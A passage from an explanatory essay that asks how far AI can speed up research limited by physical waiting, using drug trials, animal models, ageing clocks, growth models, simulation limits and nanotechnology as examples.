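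Engineers therefore deliberately vary the conditions in small reactors to imitate the swings that a cell meets in a production tank. One common design pumps cells from a well-stirred vessel through a long tube without air, where they spend about a minute before returning. Another adds sugar in bursts instead of a steady trickle. In 1998 Bylund and colleagues reported that *E. coli* produced about a fifth less cell mass when the same process ran in 9,000 litres instead of three, and they used a small reactor of this kind to study the cause.

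To choose the right swings, the engineer has to know what conditions cells encounter in the large tank. Measurements there are best, but computer simulations of the flow can provide an estimate before anyone builds the tank. These simulations do not show how the cells will respond, so the engineer still has to test that in the small reactor.

A culture of animal cells that makes an antibody often runs for about two weeks, whether it fills a 15-millilitre vessel or a factory tank. Some automated systems run 48 of the small vessels side by side, so they can compare 48 recipes in about two weeks. Testing the recipes one at a time would take nearly two years.

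## Can animals and short trials replace years of human data?

An antibody that grows well in a 15-millilitre vessel still has to work in a whole body, and no organ chip can reproduce one. Drug developers therefore test most medicines in animals first, often in mice or rats. Rodents are cheap, and according to *Experimental Models and Their Applicability in Inflammation Studies*, researchers can follow a rodent's entire life in two to three years. If mice and people obeyed the same law at different speeds, as a model ship and a real one do, researchers could convert mouse weeks into human months.

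### Mouse time and human time

Allometric scaling describes how the workings of the body change with its size. The usual formula, as given in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, is

R = aMᵇ,

where R is the metabolic rate (the energy an animal uses each second), M is its mass and a is a constant. The exponent b is often close to 3/4. An animal's energy stores are roughly proportional to M, so the time it takes to use them up is proportional to M/M^(3/4), or M^(1/4). Many other biological times follow roughly the same rule.

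A 70-kilogram person weighs 2,800 times as much as a 25-gram mouse but uses only about 385 times as much energy (2,800^(3/4)). Biological processes are predicted to take about 7 times as long in the person (2,800^(1/4)).

| Process | Mouse | Human | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-power rule | | | 7 |
| One heartbeat | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 9 |
| Pregnancy | 20 days | 38 weeks | 13 |
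| Lifespan | 2.5 years | 80 years | 32 |
| Birth to sexual maturity | 7 weeks | 13 years | about 100 |

The rule is nearly right for heartbeats, but its estimate for lifespan is too low by a factor of more than four. So a two-year mouse study could represent 15 years of human life or 64, depending on which ratio the researcher uses.

The exponent is also uncertain. According to *The Relevance of Time in Biological Scaling*, hundreds of studies have found values from 0 to more than 1, and the averages for major groups of animals and plants usually lie between 2/3 and 1. The time ratio between mouse and human is 14 instead of 7 if b is 2/3, and there is no difference in pace if b is 1. *Are All Species Created Equal?*, a 2026 critique, adds that generation times in birds and mammals do not follow the quarter-power rule.

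Scaling works better for choosing the first dose to give a person. The FDA's 2005 guidance scales doses by body surface area, which means dividing a mouse's dose per kilogram by about 12. The developer then divides by at least 10 for safety. If mice tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram without harm, a 70-kilogram volunteer would start on about 28 milligrams. The quarter-power rule would give 48 milligrams. A rough rule is good enough because that difference is small compared with the safety margin and doctors raise the dose in steps.

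But the correction for size assumes that the drug does the same thing in both species. In 2006 six volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412 at 1/500 of the dose that had been safe in monkeys, and all six ended up in intensive care. The antibody activated human immune cells in a way it did not activate the monkeys'. The difference between species is even larger for endotoxin, a poison from bacteria. *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) gives the lethal dose for most mice as 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram, while a dose hundreds of thousands of times smaller has sent a person into shock, a difference far too large to correct by dividing by 7 or 12.

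### The same data, opposite conclusions

Inflammation is the body's response to injury and infection, and severe inflammation can kill. By 2013, researchers had run nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to block it in critically ill patients, and all had failed. Seok and colleagues asked whether relying on mice was part of the reason.

They measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with serious injuries, 244 with burns and four healthy volunteers given a little endotoxin. They compared the results with those from mice with similar injuries, burns or endotoxin exposure, with 16 treated animals and 16 controls for each condition. About 4,900 of the genes whose activity changed in people had a known counterpart in mice.

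In people, the changes after injuries were very similar to those after burns, with an R² of 0.91 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Between people and mice, R² never exceeded 0.09. Depending on the condition, between 47% and 63% of the genes changed in the same direction in both species, while chance alone would give 50%. Genes in both species responded within 12 hours, but they recovered within four days in mice and after one to six months or more in patients.

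In *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2015), Takao and Miyakawa reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* explains that Seok's team had kept every gene that changed in people, regardless of its response in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa kept only genes that changed significantly in both.

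The measured agreement between mice and patients can depend heavily on which genes are counted. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 200 of these also change, 170 of them in the same direction as in patients. The other 800 hardly respond in mice, but random error makes about half of them appear to change in the same direction as in patients. Counting all 1,000 genes, about 570 agree, or 57%. Counting only the 200 that respond in both species, 85% agree. Both figures are correct, but the second leaves out the 800 genes that hardly respond in mice.

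A drug developer who finds a promising gene in mice usually wants to know whether it behaves the same way in patients. Seok and colleagues also checked this, starting from the genes that changed in mice, and R² was still only 0.22. That favours their side of the argument, at least for these mice.

Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, found that Takao and Miyakawa's method gave significant agreement in 121 of 137 comparisons, so it could hardly distinguish good mouse models from bad ones. They used all the genes instead and grouped them into pathways, sets of genes that work together. On average, the pathways in one human study predicted those in another 61% of the time, compared with 48% between human and mouse studies.

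The experiments behind the average differed widely. Mice infected by *Staphylococcus* injection or bowel puncture matched people about as well as people matched each other, at 62%. Mice given endotoxin through a stomach tube showed no relation to the human diseases. Weidner and colleagues chose the best experiments after seeing the results, so the 62% is probably somewhat too high. Still, asking whether a particular mouse experiment reproduces the pathway a drug is meant to change is more useful than asking whether mice resemble people.

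### When an early measurement can replace the outcome

Once testing moves to people, a drug trial may have to run for years before enough patients recover, fall ill or die. Researchers can finish sooner by using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as blood pressure that replaces the outcome patients care about.

A good surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice set out the stricter requirement in 1989: the measurement must capture the whole effect of the treatment. A drug's total effect is

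effect through the surrogate + effect by every other route,

and a trial that looks only at the surrogate misses the second term. If a drug prevents three deaths per hundred patients by lowering blood pressure but causes five by damaging the liver, the blood pressure readings will look excellent.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that drugs can improve a short-term measure while increasing deaths. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting them to prevent deaths. The trial accepted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, then gave half of them the drug and half a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo,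 which means the drugs had more than doubled the death rate.

HIV research has used both a poor surrogate and a good one. The poor one was the number of CD4 cells, which seemed a reasonable way to judge a drug because the virus destroys these immune cells. In the Concorde trial, which followed about 1,750 people for three years, starting the drug zidovudine early raised the CD4 count but didn't reduce AIDS or deaths.

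Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, worked much better. In a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, adding a third drug to the usual two lowered viral load further, and 6% of patients developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% on two drugs. The FDA later accepted viral load after 24 weeks for provisional approval of new HIV drugs and after 48 weeks for full approval. This saved a great deal of time, because an untreated infection typically takes about ten years to become AIDS. The virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping the virus, so they have few other ways to help patients. Measuring viral load still cannot reveal side effects, such as harm to the heart.

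To check a surrogate properly, researchers compare many finished trials to see whether the drugs that changed the measurement most also helped patients most. They need the slow trials first, just as the battery researchers had to run cells to failure before they could predict lifetimes from early cycles. A surrogate that worked for older drugs may not work for a drug that acts in a new way, because that drug may have new side effects.

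### Larger and better organised trials

The COVID-19 vaccines show how far a human study can be shortened while still measuring the real outcome. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech injected their first volunteers in April, began the main trial on 27 July and had the final result in November. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome was published, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken many years.

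Much of the time saved came from overlapping the work. Developers normally finish one phase, study the results and raise money before starting the next. Here they planned the phases together and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, though they would have had to throw the doses away if it had failed. They also benefited from years of earlier research on related coronaviruses and RNA vaccines.

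The size of the trial saved time too. If each volunteer has a chance r of falling ill per year, a trial of N people collects E cases in roughly

E/(N × r)

years. The Pfizer trial had about 43,000 volunteers and reached its result with 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. With a tenth as many volunteers and the same infection rate, it would have needed well over a year. The pandemic itself helped by making r high.

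Adding volunteers could not shorten the three weeks between the two doses, or the two months of safety monitoring that the FDA wanted for at least half of them after the second dose. A trial that follows 40,000 people for three months provides 10,000 person-years of data, the same as one that follows 1,000 people for ten years. The larger trial is better at finding a rare reaction that appears within weeks, but it cannot find one that takes five years to develop.

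Adaptive trials save time by letting researchers change the trial as results arrive, under rules fixed in advance. They may drop a failing drug, add a new one or assign more patients to the treatment that is doing best. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments at once in hospitals across the country. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after the researchers drafted the plan, and by mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Of the patients who received it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those who had the usual care.

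Sharing one comparison group also reduces the number of patients needed. Five separate trials with 2,000 people in each group need 20,000 people, but a single trial with five drugs and one shared comparison group needs 12,000. Adapting a trial as it runs works best when results come quickly. RECOVERY had each patient's result after 28 days. If results take five years, the researchers will probably have enrolled everyone before they learn anything that could change the plan.

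### How far AI-designed drugs have got

AI is used in almost every part of drug development, but it has mainly shortened the work before human trials. According to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), top scientists at several of the largest drug companies say AI has cut by up to half the time needed to produce new molecules and get them into human trials.

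The best-documented case is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI to choose the target protein, TNIK, and to design the molecule. The dates below come from the company's accounts, including *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* (Springer Nature Communities), and from the plan reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

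| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From choosing the protein to a drug candidate | 2019 to February 2021 | about 18 months |
| Animal tests, then safety tests in volunteers | February 2021 to April 2023 | 26 months |
| Phase 2a: 71 patients treated for 12 weeks | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 months |
| Analysis and preparation for phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months |
| Phase 3: 320 patients treated for 52 weeks | September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) | 39 months |
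| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 (planned) | 9 months |

Insilico says finding a drug candidate usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years out of roughly eleven. That estimate relies on an industry average, because nobody ran the same project without AI. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that after a candidate is found, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

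Some of the delay has little to do with biology. Insilico expects to need 26 months to enrol the phase 3 patients, more than twice as long as it will treat each of them. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists 47 hospitals, so each would enrol about one new patient every four months. Doubling the number of hospitals might save a year, about as much as AI saved at the start, if they could find enough patients. The 25-month gap between the two trials is also longer than the whole search for the drug.

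The early results are promising. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on placebo had lost 20 millilitres. But the 71 patients were split into four groups, so each average comes from only about 18 people. Phase 3 will test whether the gain lasts for a year.

By mid-November 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the decision, about seven years after chemists identified the compound in 2020. It is debatable whether zasocitinib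 counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers at Nimbus Therapeutics combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and the protein it blocks was already a known target. An asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI entered phase 3 in January 2026, with main results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

Other candidates have failed, including a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI, which got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Bilodeau adds that AI drugs have so far passed phase 1 more often than traditional ones, but that few have been tested and the advantage may not last. Phase 1 mostly checks safety, and by FDA figures about 70% of all drugs pass it. Only 33% pass phase 2, where a drug first has to show that it helps patients. Even a perfectly designed molecule can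 fail phase 2 if it targets the wrong protein.

### Ageing

A trial of a drug against ageing should ideally measure how long people live, which makes it very slow or very large. To reliably detect a 10% cut in the death rate, researchers would need to observe about 2,800 deaths. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, so researchers would have to follow 28,000 of them for five years. A trial in 70-year-olds cannot show what happens when people start the drug at 40, and a trial in 40-year-olds would need about ten times as many people.

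A lifespan experiment in mice takes about three years. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice, even when they first took it at 20 months old. Longer-lived animals are a better match for people, but using them gives up most of the time saved. Two American studies of rhesus monkeys, which began in the late 1980s, tested whether eating less lengthens life. After more than 20 years, one found that it did and the other found no clear benefit. The results may differ because the two studies fed the monkeys different diets and one let its comparison animals eat more freely.

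Researchers therefore want a surrogate for ageing. The main candidates are ageing clocks, formulas that estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or from proteins in the blood. Software builds these formulas by finding patterns that track people's age, health or risk of death. A clock can respond to a treatment within months, but different clocks can give different results. In the CALERIE trial, researchers asked about 200 healthy adults either to eat a quarter less for two years or to carry on as usual. The first group cut their intake by about 12%. One clock indicated that they were ageing 2% to 3% more slowly, while two others showed no significant change.

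*AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a similar test of rentosertib. Researchers applied six protein clocks to samples from the drug's phase 2a trial and found signs that it may reverse predicted biological ageing. But the patients had a serious lung disease, and scarring and inflammation change many blood proteins. A drug that treated only the lungs could lower these patients' predicted age without slowing ageing elsewhere. In the doctor's newsletter *The Arising*, Griffin (2026) sensibly treats breathing and safety as the decisive tests.

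Researchers could check the clocks without waiting decades by testing blood stored from old trials. If a blood pressure drug lengthened patients' lives, a useful clock should have slowed in the patients who took it, and drugs that saved more lives should have slowed it more. Such a study might take months, much as engineers can test pipes from old power stations instead of waiting years for new ones to creep. The results would be weaker evidence about a drug that acts in a new way. That drug might slow the clock and still shorten life, just as encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

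## How much could AI shorten research as a whole?

Checking ageing clocks against stored blood would speed up only one stage of research into ageing. The effect on a whole project depends on all its stages. If they take times t₁, t₂ and so on, and AI speeds each one up by its own factor s₁, s₂ and so on, the project takes

t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + …

Take a made-up project that lasts ten years. Four years go on thought, which AI speeds up 1,000 times. Three go on experiments that researchers can shrink, automate or run side by side, which makes them ten times faster. The last three go on waiting for something nobody can hurry. The project then takes

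4/1,000 + 3/10 + 3/1 = 3.3 years,

so it is about three times faster. The thinking now takes a day and a half, and even infinitely fast thought would save no more than that. Halving the wait would save 18 months and bring the project down to 1.8 years. For the project to go ten times faster, waiting would have to make up less than a tenth of the original ten years.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to a three-year biology project. They assume that future AI makes 24 months of mental work 100 times faster and nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, but leaves three months of biological waiting unchanged. The project shrinks from 36 months to 3.6. If nine of the 12 months in the laboratory were waiting instead of three, the project would take 9.4 months.

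The factors of 100 and 25 come from published speed-ups, many of them for single tasks. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior researchers whether such factors were plausible for whole projects. Almost all thought they were too high for designing and running experiments. The group was small and was judging AI systems that did not yet exist.

Some delays have no physical cause. One study the team cites found that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Institutions could remove much of this delay.

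The formula assumes that stages do not overlap and that the amount of work in each is fixed. Forecasters who expect very large gains mostly reject the second assumption, because they think better thinking will make many experiments shorter or unnecessary.

### Forecasts of a century in a decade

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. The first limit on intelligence he lists in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to be run one after another. But he expects the limits to loosen, for example because AI might invent cell experiments that replace animal ones.

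Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that a shortage of ideas delayed the discovery, but weaker evidence about the steps that followed. The first CRISPR medicine won approval in 2023, 11 years after researchers showed they could aim the system at a chosen piece of DNA.

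Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments and hardware have to go through a certain number of rounds. But he thinks a drug could get through development in about a year if it worked very well, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. The drug claim is the weakest part of his case, because doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to about a quarter, but the benefit takes just as long to appear if the disease is slow. The vaccine trials were quick partly because so many people were catching the virus.

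A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* raises the opposite objection, doubting that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. That is fair, but developing a way around a bottleneck also takes time.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also reaches Amodei's tenfold figure, by assuming that 10% of scientific work is a chain of insights that nobody can speed up. This is weak support for the figure, because the result depends on that assumption. The limit would be twentyfold at 5% and about threefold at 30%.

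William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar forecast for technology in general. They start from a standard economic formula:

rate of progress = α Sᵞ A^(−β),

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set γ at 3/4, so doubling the research effort speeds progress up only 1.7 times, since researchers partly duplicate each other's work. They set β at 2.4, so each doubling of A cuts the rate to about a fifth, because the easier ideas have gone.

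On these figures, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000-fold, then raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment. Even in their cautious scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

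The formula leaves out waiting time. By the formula, if effort rose ten million-fold before ideas became any harder to find, progress would be about 180,000 times faster, and a ten-year project would finish in half an hour. The tenfold allowance does not fix this. In the made-up project above, ten times more thought would save about 31 hours. The allowance makes sense only if the extra thought shortens the other stages, or if most progress comes from fields with little waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both are true.

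### Fast fields and slow fields

They point out that overall progress is an average, so the world might still get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also predicts uneven progress. Theoretical fields should speed up first because programs such as Lean can check proofs automatically, while other fields have to wait for tests.

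If AI made half of all fields 19 times faster and the other half no faster, the average speed-up would be tenfold, but a project that previously split its time equally between the two kinds of work would become only 1.9 times faster. A new power station, for example, needs both better calculations and better steel, and extra progress on one does not make up for a lack of progress on the other.

Economists call the slow parts weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links limit the growth that automation would otherwise bring. According to Markus' Academy's summary of their work, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation has produced around half of past economic growth but has not led to runaway growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth will speed up only once the vast majority of weak links have been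 automated. By contrast, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks, if automation spreads fast enough.

These are models of whole economies, so we can't use them to establish how long a particular experiment will take. MacAskill and Moorhouse's average is a reasonable measure of how much new knowledge the world gains. But when a cure or a machine depends on progress in several fields, the slowest field matters more than the average.

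An average also doesn't show when a particular technology will arrive. The research group Epoch AI complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters have studied how good AI might become but rarely how hard specific inventions are. It wants researchers to define one technology precisely, state what AI they assume, and estimate the time or resources needed. It could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could double in size within weeks.

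Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as evidence that such work can succeed. In 1903 he argued that rockets could go fast enough for space travel, and that liquid fuel would work where gunpowder would not. He was right, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years. People can correctly calculate that a machine is possible without knowing how many versions will fail before one works.

### Thinking instead of testing

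More researchers help only if they can divide up the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before moving on to the next.

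Trammell therefore adds to the usual growth models a limit on how much research effort people or AI systems can use at once. Better tools raise this limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at the same time. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, progress accelerates later. If it rises more slowly still, AI may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

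Nobody knows which case is right. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring when extra agents stop helping. He is mainly concerned with AI research, where experiments are computations. The limit is probably lower for physical research, which also needs equipment and materials.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever enough researcher to avoid many serial steps. One method in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement is to run several tests at once and untangle the complicated results afterwards.

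Suppose one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist could test a mixture of half of them, keep whichever half contains the active compound, and repeat, which takes ten rounds. A faster method is to give each compound a ten-digit binary number. The chemist makes ten mixtures, one for each digit, and puts into each mixture every compound with a 1 in that place. All ten mixtures are tested at the same time. The active compound's number has a 1 in the place of each mixture that kills the bacterium and a 0 in the others. If a test takes a day, the chemist has the answer after one day instead of ten.

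If two compounds were active, this simple code would not reliably identify them, though testing more mixtures could solve that. The compounds might also react with one another, and each test would still take a day.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest replacing one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. This works when the errors are random. If each test has a random error σ and all the tests share an error b, the average of N tests has a typical error of

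√(b² + σ²/N).

If each test has a random error of 30% and all the tests share an error of 10%, averaging a hundred tests brings the typical error down to 10.4%, and averaging a million leaves it at 10%. The short creep tests that overestimated the strength of Grade 91 steel had a shared error of this kind.

Their most ambitious suggestion is to build living equipment. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, an AI system might order a single bacterium that makes them all, or one that responds to radio signals, so the system could control it without waiting for a technician. Either would save a great deal of time once it worked, but developing it would be a research project of its own, with rounds of growing and testing cells.

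Existing data can also make an experiment unnecessary. The best example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it has predicted more than 200 million structures, which would have taken millions of researcher-years to determine by experiment. But AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over about half a century. Few other fields have anything like that collection, and most scientists don't publish their failures, which an AI system would also need as training data.

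### Building the equipment

Extra experiments need extra laboratories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note, estimates how fast robots could build more robots and factories. American manufacturers produce about 48 cents of goods a year for every dollar of buildings and machinery they use. If all those goods were buildings and machinery, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought expects good AI management to cut this to about a year.

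If the number of laboratories also doubled every year, it would take more than three years to have ten times as many and ten years to have a thousand times as many. This would seriously delay an attempt to make a century of progress in a decade, but would not rule it out. For a single project, building the equipment could be the longest stage. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and even the Liverpool robot chemist took about two years to set up.

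Forethought expects construction to speed up later, with the number of robots eventually doubling in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double that fast. Smaller things are quicker to build, as Drexler argued in 1986. But the comparison with flies is imperfect, because a fly larva grows in food that other organisms have already made, while a robot factory has to start from ore.

### Can simulation replace the experiment?

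A simulation needs no laboratory, but it can run slower than the process it simulates. To follow every atom in a piece of metal, a computer has to advance time in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. At a million steps a second, simulating a 17-minute compression test on a metal pillar would take about 32,000 years.

Physicists therefore usually simulate a much faster squeeze, which can change how the metal deforms. *Averaging Molecular Dynamics simulations to study the slow-strain rate behavior* (2026) attempted to avoid this problem, but the strengths it calculated were too inaccurate to replace tests on real pillars.

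Calculation was more successful with batteries. In 2025 Jiawei Zhang and colleagues estimated that their predictions would avoid nearly all the testing of new designs. But their system relied on the results of old, slow tests rather than simulating the battery atom by atom.

Water is hard to simulate for a different reason. The computing needed to follow every eddy in a turbulent flow grows roughly as the cube of the Reynolds number. A full-sized spillway has a Reynolds number 164 times that of its 1/30-scale model, so simulating it in full takes about 4.4 million times as much computing. Engineers replace the smaller eddies with formulas fitted to past experiments. These formulas are often good enough for predicting the discharge over a spillway, but much less dependable for the air trapped in the water.

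Exact calculations in chemistry are harder still. One unit of table salt, a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so describing all 28 together takes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists avoid this with density functional theory, which tracks only the density of electrons at each point and so needs just 1,000 numbers on the same grid. But nobody knows the exact formula for turning that density into energy, so chemists use approximations and check them against experiments or calculations that take more computing time.

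### Could nanotechnology need only a few trials?

The dispute over Drexler's molecular machines is largely about how much such calculations can establish. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, describes one group's attempt to develop these machines. In the early 2000s the group designed a microscopic tool to place two carbon atoms at a time on a diamond surface. Its calculations showed that the atoms would readily bond to the surface, but that leaving them there took more energy than pulling them away again with the tool. In the group's first simulations, the better of two designs failed in four out of five attempts. In a later simulation, it worked every time.

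Only an experiment could show which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham began work in 2008 and spent ten months getting a few poor images of the diamond surface. Without good images, nobody could have told whether the atoms had landed. One cause of the poor images was the microscope's tip. The team could repair a damaged tip on the spot when working on silicon, but on diamond it had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. The group's simulations had not covered this problem. The team switched to silicon and made much better progress.

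In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their account of nanotechnology with biology. They describe algae as solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, can build a huge variety of structures from genetic instructions. They argue that engineers could go much further than evolution, which can usually keep a change only if it is useful on its own. They expect physical tests to delay a superhuman AI only slightly.

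They make a good case that better molecular machines are possible, but they do not show how many trials it would take to design one. Suppose engineers must solve 50 problems one after another, and each problem takes three rounds of testing. The 150 rounds would take five months if each lasted a day, nearly three years if each lasted a week, and more than 37 years if each lasted three months. Much of the disagreement is about how many rounds are needed and how long each takes, and nobody has measured either.

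A reader who replied to titotal guessed that a million superhuman AIs would have about a 50% chance of developing some very powerful kind of molecular factory within a few years, but only about a 5% chance of developing one made of diamond-like material. The reader admitted that the 50% had no real basis. The reader also thought an automated laboratory might take one or two years to build, while titotal expected it to take more than a few.

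Proteins are the most likely way to get started quickly. Researchers have a huge collection of measured protein structures, and AI-designed proteins already bind their targets often enough that testing a few dozen designs at once may yield one that works. Diamond tools have no comparable record, so their designers should expect many more rounds of testing. But protein machines would lack much of the speed that made Drexler's stiff machines attractive.

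### Estimates for three projects

The table applies the bottleneck formula to three kinds of project. **All the results are estimates.** In the slow case, AI makes thought and paperwork five times faster, doubles the speed of making and handling things, and leaves waiting unchanged. The gain in thought and paperwork is limited because people still check much of it. In the fast case, thought and paperwork are 100 times faster, making and handling things is ten times faster, and waiting time is halved. Both cases assume that AI is at least as good as human experts, that the equipment already exists, and that stages do not overlap.

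| Project | Thought and paperwork | Making and handling | Waiting | Total today | Estimated total with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids: design and test a spillway | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months | 24 months | 3 to 10 months | 2 to 8 times |
| Materials: develop and rate a steel for hot pipes | 36 months | 48 months | 46 months | 130 months | 28 to 77 months | 1.7 to 4.6 times |
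| Biology: complete and publish a laboratory study | 52 months | 10 months | 10 months | 72 months | 6.5 to 25 months | 3 to 11 times |

The spillway times are assumptions. The wait is two months of test runs plus two months for approval. A smaller model would save little of that time and might leave the water too shallow. To halve the wait, engineers would need to run several models side by side and get approval faster. If regulators came to trust simulation completely, engineers would no longer need physical models or test runs, and the fast case would drop to about five weeks plus computing time.

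The times for the steel are also assumptions, except for the length of the creep tests. Results can be extrapolated to at most three times the length of the tests, so a rating for 100,000 hours needs tests of about 33,000 hours, or 46 months. Halving that would require hotter tests and proof that the steel ages in the same way at the higher temperature. In the fast case, creep tests take up 23 of the 28 months, and doubling the speed of thought again would save five days.

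The biology figures come from the eight researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted. Their projects took six years on average, of which mental work and paperwork took 52 months and experiments took 20. Splitting those 20 months equally between handling and waiting is an assumption. Biology has the largest speed-up in the table because analysis, writing and publication now take so much of the time.

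The biology estimate covers only the time until the study is published. If the study led to a drug like rentosertib, each patient in the final trial would have to take it for a year, which is longer than the whole study takes in the fast case.
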